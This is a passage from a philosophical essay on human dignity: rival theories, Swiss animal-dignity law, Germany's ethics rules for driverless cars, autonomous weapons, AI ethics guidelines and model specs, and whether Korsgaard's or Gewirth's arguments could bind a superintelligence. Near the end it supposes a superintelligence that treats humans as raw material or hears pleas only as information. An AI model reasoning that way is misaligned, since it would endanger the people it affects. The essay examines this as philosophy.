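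No value of D, however large, makes a person inviolable. Suppose a gangster will murder two hostages unless a police officer kills an innocent bystander. Each murder violates the victim's dignity, so refusing results in a loss of 2L + 2D, while killing the bystander results in a loss of L + D. Judged by these totals, the officer should kill the bystander whatever the value of D, because raising D also makes the two murders worse. Protecting the bystander requires a limit on what the officer may do, however highly we value the bystander. This is close to Kant's point that dignity is not a very high price.

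Still, most people who watched the play thought the number of people saved mattered once it was large enough, and a finite D explains why someone might refuse to kill one person to save five but agree to do so to save a million. The formula, however, is more exact than anyone's knowledge of D. A hospital board that set D at 12 could not explain why it hadn't chosen 9 or 40, so the number would hide the vagueness that critics disliked in "dignity".

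### Justifying an act to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a way to avoid adding up different people's objections. As Suikkanen summarizes it in *Contractualism*, an action is right when it follows moral principles that no one could reasonably reject. We decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle by comparing her objection with other people's objections to the alternatives, one person at a time.

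In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting very painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we added up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would outweigh his pain. Scanlon instead compares Jones with each viewer separately. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, so we must free him however many people are watching. Comparing people one at a time also changes the result of the sum based on Foster's method, because no single student gains as much from practising on the unconscious woman as she loses.

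Scanlon's principle protects people less when others stand to lose as much as they do. If a surgeon could save five patients by killing one, the one would object to dying, but so would each of the five. Comparing the one with each of the five in turn gives a tie, which something else has to break. Scanlon can say that people have a stronger objection to being killed than to not being rescued. That is plausible but needs an explanation, and inherent dignity is one candidate. His principle may even permit shooting down the doomed airliner, which the German court forbade, because a passenger would lose a few minutes of life and a spectator might lose fifty years.

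Scanlon's principle would probably have let Wackenheim keep his job. He lost his income and his place in a troupe, and probably no other person with dwarfism lost as much because of the shows. But the principle would still require the mayor to listen to the others with dwarfism, which a simple rule of consent would not.

The principle is least clear about beings that cannot give or assess reasons. According to the research site Politika, Scanlon's theory covers only the legitimate demands we make of one another on our own behalf. We can still call it immoral to torture an animal for pleasure, but not because the animal could reject the principle we acted on. Babies can't reject principles either, but Scanlon includes them, and people with severe cognitive disabilities, because he thinks being born to human parents is a strong reason to treat someone as owed a justification. Singer would call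 that species bias. Scanlon also considers imagining a trustee who objects on behalf of those who cannot speak, but a trustee could represent a dog just as well as a baby.

### Sangiovanni's case against dignity

The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni wants to keep moral equality and human rights but give them a different foundation. In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), he sets two tests for older theories of dignity. A theory must explain why we have dignity and what gives it to us, and it must explain how we can all have it equally. He argues that the aristocratic, Christian and Kantian traditions all fail.

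By aristocratic dignity Sangiovanni means high rank and the bearing that suits it. If torture is wrong because it stops people from standing tall, he argues, then a heroic prisoner who keeps her bearing has no complaint against her torturer. People with better bearing would also have a stronger claim to respect. The explanation also seems to miss the point, since what matters in a torture chamber is suffering, humiliation and cruelty. Etinson (2019), in *On ‘aristocratic’ dignity*, replies that these objections succeed only against dignity as bearing. Torture takes away what he calls condition dignity, which people have when others treat them as they should be treated, but the prisoner keeps her status dignity and so still has a complaint. The reply works, and it helps Waldron too. But Etinson admits that he does not know what gives people this status, so he has not passed Sangiovanni's first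 test.

Sangiovanni argues that the absolute rules of Christian bioethics, especially those of Catholic natural law, depend on an implausible theory of human essence assumed at the start. This objection would apply to the account of human nature that Frantz and colleagues take from Aquinas.

Sangiovanni discusses two ways of reading Kant. On what he calls the Regress reading, things such as a walk or a piano have value because people value them, so people themselves must have a different kind of value. On the Address reading, anyone who makes a demand or offers a reason already treats the listener as having equal authority to make demands and assess reasons, and dignity is the name for that authority. Sangiovanni thinks neither reading passes both tests. In *Human Rights in a Kantian Key* (Sangiovanni, 2019), a reply to the Kantian philosopher Luigi Caranti, he asks why the mere capacity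 to set moral goals should have dignity, rather than a good person's use of that capacity. He also asks why dignity does not vary from person to person if the capacity does.

A common answer to the problem of variation is that only a minimum matters. Sagar (2017), in *Back to basics*, explains this idea, which Waldron borrows from Rawls, by noting that someone in San Francisco and someone who has just crossed the border from Oregon are equally in California. Likewise, everyone above some threshold of reason might be equally a person. Sangiovanni objects that we still need to know why being above the threshold should matter more than how far above it someone is. For example, an employer may reasonably ask to see students' marks even if their school gives the same certificate to everyone who scores above 50.

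### His ban on treating others as inferior

Sangiovanni's alternative is to ask when and why it is wrong to treat someone as inferior, rather than to look for a quality that makes people equal. He considers slavery, torture, segregation, caste and genocide, and finds five kinds of treatment in them: stigmatising people, dehumanising them, using them as instruments, treating them as objects and treating adults as infants. He thinks these are wrong when they amount to what he calls social cruelty.

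Taraborrelli quotes a definition of social cruelty as the "unauthorized, harmful, and wrongful use of another's vulnerability" to attack or destroy their capacity to have an integral sense of self. A sense of self is a person's idea of the values, commitments and relationships that make her who she is. Everyone needs a fairly stable one to live well, and nobody can maintain it entirely alone, so other people have the power to destroy it. They therefore owe each person what Sangiovanni calls opacity respect, which means not prying into her life or exposing it without her permission. On this account, the woman whose gown would not close in the hospital corridor has a complaint that need not mention dignity.

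Galeotti (2018), in *How We Are Morally Equal and How We Ought to Respect Each*, sees an advantage in starting with violations, because people can more easily agree that something is intolerable than agree on which value explains why. Sangiovanni also judges an act by its social meaning, not just by the agent's intention, so a receptionist's sneer at a homeless man can be wrong even if she meant nothing by it and he was too drunk to mind.

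Other philosophers have found gaps in the account. Maffettone (2018), in *Editor's Introduction*, reports Ariel Zylberman's argument that the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who was a slave, kept his sense of self intact because his master gave him the freedom to develop as a philosopher. His master still treated him as a moral inferior by owning him. Some hierarchies are also not obviously cruel to those who grow up in them. Pope Leo XIII taught in the late nineteenth century that a wife should obey her husband as a companion and not as a servant, and many women presumably built a secure sense of self around that role. But this example doesn't help defenders of dignity, since Leo added that such obedience lacked neither honour nor dignity.

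A more serious gap concerns people who have little or no sense of self. Galeotti points out that this includes very young children and some people with severe mental disabilities, so Sangiovanni's own theory has the problem he found in accounts based on reason. He accepts this in part, writing in a passage Etinson quotes that beings without self-consciousness "lack the bundle of rights constitutive of equal moral status". They keep what he calls basic moral status, which requires us to treat their good as mattering for its own sake. But in a passage Maffettone quotes, he also says that we cannot tell from basic moral status alone that enslaving someone is wrong, or which ways of using someone are violations.

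Basic status could offer quite weak protection. Pepper and Voigt criticise a view that Daniel Bell and Wang Pei call "subordination without cruelty", which allows people to exploit animals for human ends as long as they do not treat them cruelly. Sangiovanni does not apply this view to disabled humans, and Etinson thinks it would be outrageous if Sangiovanni's theory allowed anyone to objectify or stigmatise them. Galeotti tries to strengthen their protection by giving them full fundamental rights, including a right not to be demeaned, but not political rights. She bases this on our indignation when someone mistreats them and on their ability to return affection. Her argument covers Steve and his family, but not the unconscious man with the paper hat, because he cannot return affection.

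Consent also matters in this theory, since cruelty has to be unauthorised. Karp (2018), in *Humanity Without Dignity*, notes that people who join an army agree to dehumanising treatment, which can then fall outside the concern of human rights. Wackenheim could say the same about his job. But other people with dwarfism had not authorised the shows, and Sangiovanni could object to what the shows expressed about them.

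His view on sacrificing one person for many is harder to work out. Using someone as an instrument is on his list, and he sets no number of lives at which the ban stops applying. But not all such use counts. In one of his examples, a person who glances at a stranger's watch to find out the time uses the stranger as a clock without denying his equality. The definition forbids only *wrongful* use, so we need another principle to decide whether killing one person to save a thousand is wrongful.

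Etinson and Karp both doubt that Sangiovanni has left dignity behind. Karp thinks he has added a fourth theory of dignity to the three he rejects, and Etinson says that humiliation and dehumanisation are attacks on dignity as most people understand it. If they are right, he has clarified the concept more than replaced it. Sagar objects that people also vary in how vulnerable they are to cruelty, so it is unclear why their vulnerability makes them equals. He adds that Sangiovanni does not try to persuade anyone who denies moral equality. One such person was Hastings Rashdall, an English clergyman and philosopher who thought the defence of "higher" races might require sacrificing countless members of others. That limit is reasonable in a book for people who already believe in equality, but it means the book gives members of those other races no argument to use against Rashdall.

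### Five cases compared

The table compares each replacement with inherent dignity, taken as inviolable. "More" and "less" mean more or less protection than dignity gives.

| Case | Inherent dignity | Informed consent | Equal consideration with aggregation | Justifiability to each person | Ban on treating others as inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An infant | Full protection | Less: a parent decides | The same against pain, less against painless killing | The same, if human birth is enough | Unclear: her sense of self has yet to develop |
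| A person with a profound cognitive disability | Full protection | Less: a guardian decides | The same against pain, none if she can feel nothing | The same, if human birth is enough | Less: only basic status if she lacks self-consciousness |
| A willing participant in his own degradation | Disputed: may protect his choice or overrule it | More for his choice, less against degradation | Depends on everyone's total gains and losses | More for his choice, unless someone has a stronger objection | More for his choice, unless the act also degrades others |
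| One person sacrificed for many | Full protection | The same, if refusal is final | Less: ends when two lives are at stake | The same against small gains to many, less when others would lose as much | Unclear: depends on what makes a use wrongful |
| Animals and other beings far less able than the agent | None, unless they are human | None, unless lack of consent rules out all use | More: equal suffering counts equally | More, if a trustee may object for them | More, but how much is open |

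The dignity column looks strong partly because dignity's defenders define it as covering every human. Singer could protect infants and unconscious patients just as fully by adding a clause covering them, but he would want a reason for the clause. The comparison therefore shows what people would lose if everyone accepted inherent dignity and then gave it up, but not that anyone was right to accept it.

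Animals gain from most of these replacements because human dignity never covered them. The last row would also include humans if the agent were a superintelligence. Inherent dignity would still cover humans, but only if the superintelligence accepted it, and humans have not usually accepted anything similar for animals.

### Swiss animals

Switzerland is an exception, at least on paper. In 1992 it became the first country to protect the dignity of animals, through a constitutional provision that is now Article 120. The article is mainly about gene technology. It requires the federal government to "take account of the dignity of living beings" when regulating the use of genetic material from animals, plants and other organisms, so under the article plants have dignity too.

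The Animal Welfare Act of 2008 put the idea into practice. *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity*, which favors much stronger protection, goes through the Act's first three articles. The Act's stated purpose is to protect the dignity and welfare of animals, but it applies only to vertebrates and any invertebrates the government adds, guided by evidence about what they can feel. It defines dignity as the animal's inherent worth, which people disregard if they put a strain on the animal that "cannot be justified by overriding interests". Strain includes pain and anxiety, but also humiliation, major changes to the animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive use as an instrument.

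This is broader than Singer's principle in one respect. Dyeing a sheep pink for an advertisement might count as a strain even if the sheep neither noticed nor cared, and then somebody would have to justify it. But it is also much weaker, because the animal's worth is weighed against human interests. *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity* compares this with a position that Robert Nozick described in 1974 as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Even that comparison may be too generous to the law, since a utilitarian like Singer would give an animal's pain the same weight as a human's.

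In 2009 Switzerland's highest court applied this weighing and upheld a ban on two experiments on macaque monkeys in Zurich, because the expected benefits did not justify the strain on the animals. Swiss law also prohibits trade in cat and dog fur, though the same article points out that the methods used to kill dogs abroad are basically those that Swiss slaughterhouses use on cattle.

The Act's protection of dignity has not stopped people from killing animals for food, because it does not extend to life. The writers give the example of the chicken hot dog that IKEA sells in Switzerland for 1.50 francs. They also mention that using an animal's organs to save a human patient counts as humiliating the animal, while eating it does not. A rabbit in a laboratory has different legal protection from a similar rabbit in someone's home, although their inherent worth is presumably the same.

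They conclude that the test for respecting animal dignity has become a tool for using animals, because anyone who offers a basic justification can claim to have respected it. The macaque case suggests that this conclusion is too strong, since the researchers offered a justification and still lost. But humans always do the weighing, and nearly all those who benefit are human too. In the earlier formula, Swiss animals have a D above zero, but humans set its value.

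The writers want Parliament to make animal dignity absolute or, if that proves too much, to rename it, for example as "integrity". Swiss voters had already rejected a smaller change in September 2022, when almost 63% voted against adding to the constitution that an animal's dignity includes a claim not to live in intensive farming. The campaigners' proposal allowed up to 25 years for the transition.

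## What happens when dignity is written into rules for machines?

Swiss officials can weigh an animal experiment when a researcher applies to do it. The programmers of a driverless car must decide far more in advance, because the car may have to act within a fraction of a second, without human guidance. If a law requires them to respect human dignity, they need to know what that means for their software.

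### Rule 9

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. They included philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the group. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty rules the following June.

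Rule 9 covers accidents that a car can no longer avoid. It strictly prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The rule also prohibits people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who have no part in them.

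The ban on using personal features follows directly from inherent dignity. If an old woman and a child have equal worth, a car may not steer towards the woman because she has fewer years left. A programmer can obey this without a theory of dignity, and an inspector can check whether the software uses an estimate of age when it chooses a path. (A system that learns from examples might still pick up a preference that nobody wrote down.)

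The other two parts of the rule are harder to reconcile. Suppose a car's brakes fail, and it will kill two people if it stays in its lane and one if it swerves. Programming that reduces casualties would make it swerve, which looks a lot like offsetting one victim against two.

The commission answers that the programmer decides before the accident, when "the identity of the injured or killed parties is not yet known". Suppose the three people are equally likely to be in any of the three places. If cars always stay in their lane, each person has a two in three chance of being hit. If cars always swerve, the chance is one in three. So before the accident, all three have a reason to want the car to swerve, including the one it will kill. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone. It concludes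 that such programming need not violate the constitution's guarantee of dignity, provided it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

When the constitutional court forbade the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, it rejected the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding. The commission's argument doesn't depend on consent, only on everyone's interest in a lower risk. The commission says that lawmakers should follow the court's judgment and that cars are different, but the difference is hard to state. Parliament, like a programmer, set its rule before anyone knew who would be affected. If the power to shoot had lowered everyone's risk, the comparison with vaccination would seem to support it too. A defender can reply that a minister would have been deciding about particular passengers, whereas a programmer never does. But a car's sensors also detect particular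 people before it swerves, and parliament could in theory have left the minister's decision to a computer. It would be odd if the passengers were protected only when a human gave the order.

The condition that everyone benefit in equal measure also causes trouble. A woman who always cycles to work alone will be outnumbered in almost any accident that involves a choice, while a family of five in a minibus will usually be in the larger group. A rule that minimises deaths helps the family much more than her, and might raise her risk. Taken literally, the condition would exclude much of the programming that the commission wanted to allow.

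The commission called the killing of a person by an autonomous vehicle "wrong without exception" and refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it also said that manufacturers would not be liable if they had done everything people could reasonably expect to make the car safe, just as they are not liable for every death an airbag causes. So part of the absolute ban survives, as a judgment that the death is wrong, while the programmer works with probabilities.

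The members could not agree on one case, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many can be saved. Requiring the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to them, but they did not settle on it and asked for more research. This case could include many of the accidents in which a car would have any choice, as well as a hijacked airliner heading for a stadium.

The commission mentioned dignity again when it discussed the person in the car. In its example, a car on a hillside road detects children playing ahead and can avoid them only by going over the cliff. The members held that obliging the driver to die for others would be incompatible with the "special dignity" of the individual. They were also uneasy about leaving the choice to a programmer, even one who chose correctly, because people would then no longer decide for themselves in matters of life and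 death. But the children have dignity too, and rule 9 forbids sacrificing people who are not involved in the traffic, though it is not obvious whether children playing on a road count as involved.

### What reached the statute book

In March 2021 the German government sent parliament a bill on driverless vehicles, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). It required each vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

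The word "dignity" appears in the explanatory notes rather than in this clause. There the government states that any rules for such dilemmas must satisfy the constitution's guarantee of dignity and the right to life. The clause also leaves out rule 9's ban on offsetting victims, which had divided the commission. When parliament passed the law that summer, it enacted only the part of rule 9 that was easy to state.

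Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the law does not define personal features, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a pedestrian crossing against the lights differently from one obeying them. (Lütge had been a member of the commission.) The law also does not state plainly whether the number of people matters. They think it plausible that the law follows the constitutional court in refusing to offset some lives against others, but they want public authorities to state the rule clearly, because car companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide.

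A company that has to ship software cannot wait for that statement. Its engineers will program the car with some way of choosing between one person and two, even if it is only to brake and stay in its lane. But the question has not been urgent. In May 2026, the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, reported in *Autonomes Fahren* that driverless vehicles may still operate only in approved areas and that manufacturers have not introduced them in significant numbers. Courts have therefore had few chances to interpret the clause.

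The commission was more willing to accept a crude rule where one was workable. Rule 7 requires cars to damage property rather than injure people. The members knew this could go wrong if, for instance, the property was a road tanker full of oil or part of a city's power supply. They adopted the rule anyway because it would prevent the most harm in most cases and engineers could program it.

### Death by algorithm

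Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack people without further human intervention. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, was one of the first to argue that this violates human dignity.

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asked whether such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm at least as well as humans do, and whether they should be used if they can. He called human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low", and accepted that machines might avoid mistakes and atrocities that soldiers commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge. But he concluded that the weapons should not be used even if they became clearly better than humans at targeting and could save many lives. He admitted that dignity is "a less clearly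 defined right" than the right to life.

Several writers have tried to say exactly what the indignity is. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a Kantian version, in which a programmed machine that kills a human treats a rational being as a mere object. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) collects others. Heyns thought the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity. He added that the people in whose name the machine kills lose the opportunity to make a moral decision. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot respect the value of a life or grasp what its loss means.

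Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, thinks there are many strong reasons to ban autonomous weapons, but she advises campaigners not to rely exclusively on dignity. She argues that the concept is ambiguous and that, although autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, so do other weapons and technologies. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher had also criticised the appeal to dignity two years earlier.

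Her point about other weapons is easy to see. A man killed in his sleep by a cruise missile cannot appeal to anybody's humanity, and a landmine cannot understand what a life is worth. A defender of Heyns can answer that a person chose to launch the missile at that house, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill a man without anybody having decided that he in particular should die. That distinguishes autonomous weapons from missiles, but not from landmines, which harm whoever steps on them. If the indignity is that nobody considered the victim, people have been inflicting it for a long time. This may only show that landmines are worse than we thought. Many countries have banned them, though mainly because they maim civilians.

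Docherty's version also depends on machines being unable to understand the value of a human life, which could change. If an AI system did come to understand it, her reason for not letting the system decide to kill would no longer apply, though Sharkey doubts that this will ever happen. Heyns's point would still apply, because the people who hand over the decision would be giving up a moral choice however well the machine made it.

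*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity*, a chapter from Leiden University, builds its whole case on that last idea. It argues that we violate the dignity of the living when we delegate "complex, value-based decisions" to machines, and it rejects the claim that these weapons violate the dignity of the people they kill. This avoids the comparison with the missile, but it makes the wrong a loss of moral agency among the attacker's citizens, which may matter little to a villager under attack.

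The villager might also prefer the machine. Suppose soldiers clearing a village where 1,000 civilians live would kill ten of them by mistake, and autonomous weapons would kill four. Each civilian's risk falls from 1% to 0.4%, and nobody knows beforehand which six people would be saved. By the reasoning the German commission used for cars, every villager has an interest in the machines being used. Heyns would still reject them on grounds of dignity, even though six more villagers would die.

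He could say that the commission's reasoning about cars doesn't apply to weapons. A car isn't meant to hit anyone, and its programming only limits the damage when something has gone wrong, whereas a weapon is meant to kill the people it selects. This argument works well for the fighters a weapon targets, but less well for civilians, whom neither the soldiers nor the machines are meant to kill.

Even so, campaigners have a reason to keep the dignity argument. Much of the case against these weapons is that they can't reliably distinguish fighters from civilians, and better engineering could gradually weaken that objection. It would not answer the argument that machines shouldn't hold the power of life and death at all. Nor would it remove the worry, which Sharkey also reports, that governments will go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers, though that worry doesn't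 depend on dignity.

For practical purposes, Heyns himself turned to the more definite test of whether humans keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. He would ban only the weapons that fail it. This test replaces dignity in the actual rule, and diplomats can argue about it in terms of buttons and time limits. But it is also vague in places. An officer who spends twenty minutes on each target is in control, and one who approves a list of 400 names without reading it is not, but somebody has to decide how much review between those extremes is enough.

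Diplomats have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed these weapons every year since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Before the November conference in Geneva, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, and campaigners, including Pope Leo XIV, urged governments to hurry. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

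It would be unfair to blame the vagueness of dignity for this. One state can block a consensus however clear the principle is, and the proposal that failed was about human control and accountability, which are more definite than dignity. States that want these weapons would probably oppose a precise ban at least as much as a vague one.

### Treaties and model constitutions

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, found that only 13 of 84 sets of guidelines mentioned dignity, while 73 called for transparency. None of the 13 defined dignity beyond specifying that humans have it and robots do not, though many indicated what it entails, such as avoiding harm or not classifying people automatically. The survey predates the chatbots that most people now use.

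The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, gives dignity a more prominent place. Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. The article doesn't define either term, but the convention's explanatory report says more about dignity than the 1997 report on the biomedicine convention did. It describes dignity as the inherent worth of each individual, whatever their background or circumstances. It warns against using AI in ways that dehumanise people or reduce them to data points, and against making AI systems seem human in a way that interferes with human dignity. It also calls autonomy one important aspect of dignity, whereas Macklin treated the two words as synonyms.

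This is enough to identify some clear cases. A welfare office treats a disabled man as a data point if it lets a program cut off his benefits and gives him nobody to talk to. A ministry would still not know whether an AI companion for lonely pensioners is a kindness or an indignity, since the companion works partly by seeming human. The convention lets each state choose its own measures, so two governments could reach opposite answers and both claim to comply.

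Companies that build language models write documents describing how the models should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It lists a few things Claude should do for users regardless of what the operator (the business that deploys the model) instructs. One is to maintain basic dignity in its interactions with users and ignore instructions to demean or disrespect them in ways they would not want.

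The last six words make the rule depend largely on what the user wants. A comedy app may insult a user's haircut if he asks, but a bank may not instruct its assistant to sneer at customers who are in debt. This is dignity as empowerment, and under such a rule Wackenheim would have kept his job. It is also close to a rule about consent, and Macklin might say that "dignity" adds little to it. Perhaps the word adds the idea that sneering needs the customer's permission even if it does no measurable harm.

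Anthropic's constitution does not define dignity. The company says it generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, and that ethical words it uses without further clarification carry their ordinary meaning. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a short list of dangers, such as helping to make biological weapons. OpenAI takes a somewhat different approach in its Model Spec. In a late 2025 version, the company commits to human safety and human rights, and promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy.

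A rule that leaves the meaning of a word to judgment can work, as the ban on "degrading treatment" by police officers does, but there a prisoner can complain and judges gradually settle what the phrase requires. A user whom a chatbot has talked down to can close the window or write to the company, but there is no public body of rulings from which developers could learn what earlier models got wrong.

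Undefined terms are common in AI research too. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that most never define "values". Many rely on preferences instead, treating a rater's choice between two answers as showing what people value. This gives an exact result but could miss dignity altogether. If most raters laughed at a joke about a man with a disability and preferred it to a duller answer, the data would favour the joke.

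### How consistently models read a principle

A vague principle is more useful in a machine if different models, or the same model on different days, apply it the same way. Researchers have begun to test this kind of consistency, but not for the principle of dignity.

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to favour one legitimate value over another, and gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in over 70,000 cases. The researchers also asked three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement arose because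 the spec was ambiguous or two of its principles conflicted.

These scenarios were meant to be difficult, so the figures exaggerate how often models disagree in ordinary use. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. But the Model Spec is long and detailed for a document of its kind, and it still left its readers room to disagree. A single word such as "dignity" would probably leave more room, although a long document also has more clauses that can conflict.

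A second experiment from the same year borrowed from how courts handle unclear statutes. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Lucy He and colleagues had a panel of models judge whether answers complied with written principles, using 5,000 scenarios based on real conversations. Rewriting the ambiguous rules, as a legislature would, made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent. So did leaving the rules unchanged and telling the models how to interpret them, as courts do with canons of construction. A drafter who wants more consistency can therefore keep a broad principle and add instructions on how to read it.

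*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, supports broad principles more directly. It reports that the largest models behaved fairly harmlessly when trained with little more than the instruction to do what is best for humanity, without a list of traits to avoid. More specific principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

Neither of the 2025 experiments isolated the effect of the word "dignity", but a similar test could do so easily. Researchers could give a dozen models the case of the two hospital workers, the paper hat and the unconscious patient, along with a few hundred others. They would tell half of the models to respect human dignity and the other half never to mock, expose or demean a patient, then count the disagreements within each group. The second group would probably agree more often about the paper hat, but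 the cases not covered by its list of forbidden acts would be more interesting.

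## Could an argument for dignity bind any rational agent, including a superintelligence?

A language model that follows an instruction to respect human dignity does so because people trained it to follow instructions. A superintelligence might need a better reason. Governments made the promise in the Universal Declaration, and no machine was a party to it. The story of the unconscious man and the paper hat appals most people, but a superintelligence could explain their reaction as a product of human evolution without sharing it.

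Some philosophers argue for dignity without relying on treaties or feelings. They start from a claim that an agent cannot deny while acting, such as that its own purposes are worth pursuing, and try to show that anyone who accepts it must also respect other agents. If such an argument worked, any being that acts for reasons would be mistaken to treat humans as raw material, however intelligent it was.

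### Korsgaard on valuing yourself

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known modern version of Kant's argument in *The Sources of Normativity*, a series of lectures from 1992. In outline:

1. A person who can reflect does not simply act on her desires. She has to decide whether a desire is a reason to act.
2. She decides by asking whether acting on it fits a description under which she values herself, such as mother, nurse or Quaker. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
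3. She could give up any one of these identities, but not all of them, because then she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs some identity because she is human, meaning a being that reflects and needs reasons. So whenever she treats an identity as a source of reasons, she relies on the importance of her own humanity.
5. If she acts at all, therefore, she must value her humanity, which is her capacity to set ends for herself.
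6. She must value the same capacity in everyone else. **(This is the step most critics reject.)**

Korsgaard needs the later steps because the early ones exclude very little. She admits that an egoist, who always acts in his own long-term interest, consistently follows a principle. But he lacks a reason to care about anyone else.

Steps 2 to 5 are also open to dispute. Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, gives the example of a father who buys his daughter a toy. On Korsgaard's account, his reason comes from his identity as her father, but many philosophers would say it comes from the happiness the toy will give her, however he sees himself. Stern also doubts step 4. A loving son may know that he could have turned out differently with another upbringing, but this gives him no reason to wonder whether he should visit his sick mother. If he can stop reflecting there, he never has to rely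 on the value of humanity in general.

Stern prefers another version of the argument, which he introduces with the example of eating a piece of chocolate cake. The cake is not good in itself, but I think it is worth eating because it would be good for me. That would be no reason to eat it if I thought I was worthless, so in choosing the cake I treat myself as valuable. Stern thinks a more careful version of this argument succeeds if we accept Korsgaard's view that nothing has value independently of the beings who value it.

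He also warns that Satan, following the simple version, would conclude that he must value his devilish nature. A superintelligence could similarly agree that it has to value something about itself, but decide that this is its superhuman understanding, which no human shares. Korsgaard would reply that it must value its capacity to choose ends at all, since its other qualities matter to it only because it can choose, and the argument helps humans only if this reply works.

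### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard herself explains why consistency is not enough to get from step 5 to step 6. If my capacity to set ends makes my desires count, consistency can force me to admit that your humanity matters to you just as mine matters to me, but it doesn't follow that yours has to matter to me. In a game of chess, I can see that my opponent has an excellent reason to take my queen without having any reason to help her do it.

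Korsgaard therefore argues differently, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle private. She argues that reasons cannot be private either. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you will probably feel you owe me an excuse. Suppose you are tormenting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think the other person ought to stop. You would make that demand simply as a person, so you have to accept it from me. You could avoid this only by hearing my words as noise, which Korsgaard thinks is impossible for anyone who knows the language.

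Critics have mostly been unconvinced. Stern quotes John Skorupski's answer that an egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because other people can understand them. They can even agree that these are good reasons for the egoist without acquiring those reasons themselves, as with the chess players.

The egoist can also say that Korsgaard has only described human psychology. Korsgaard anticipates this and answers that anyone who listens to the argument has "already admitted that each of us is someone". But I may be able to admit that you are someone without admitting that your pain gives me a reason to stop. People find it hard to ignore a cry for help, perhaps because of evolution, but a machine could understand a plea and treat it only as information about what the speaker will do next.

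### Gewirth on what every agent needs

Alan Gewirth, who taught philosophy at the University of Chicago, tried to reach a similar result in *Reason and Morality* (1978) from what agents need. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his reasoning from the agent's own point of view. Slightly expanded, it goes:

1. I act for a purpose, and I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that it is worth achieving.
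2. I cannot expect to achieve any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. Other people should therefore not interfere with my having them.
4. In other words, I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. I claim these rights simply because I am an agent, so I must accept that every agent has them. **(Critics reject this step, or the "should" in step 3 that it depends on.)**

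In step 1, Gewirth uses "good" to mean that the agent thinks the action is worth doing, not that it is moral. A burglar thinks this about his burglary. Freedom means controlling what you do by your own unforced choice, so violence, coercion and deception can all take it away. Well-being has three levels. The basic level includes life, health and food. The second consists of keeping what you have, so theft and broken promises damage it. The third consists of what expands your abilities, such as education, income and self-esteem.

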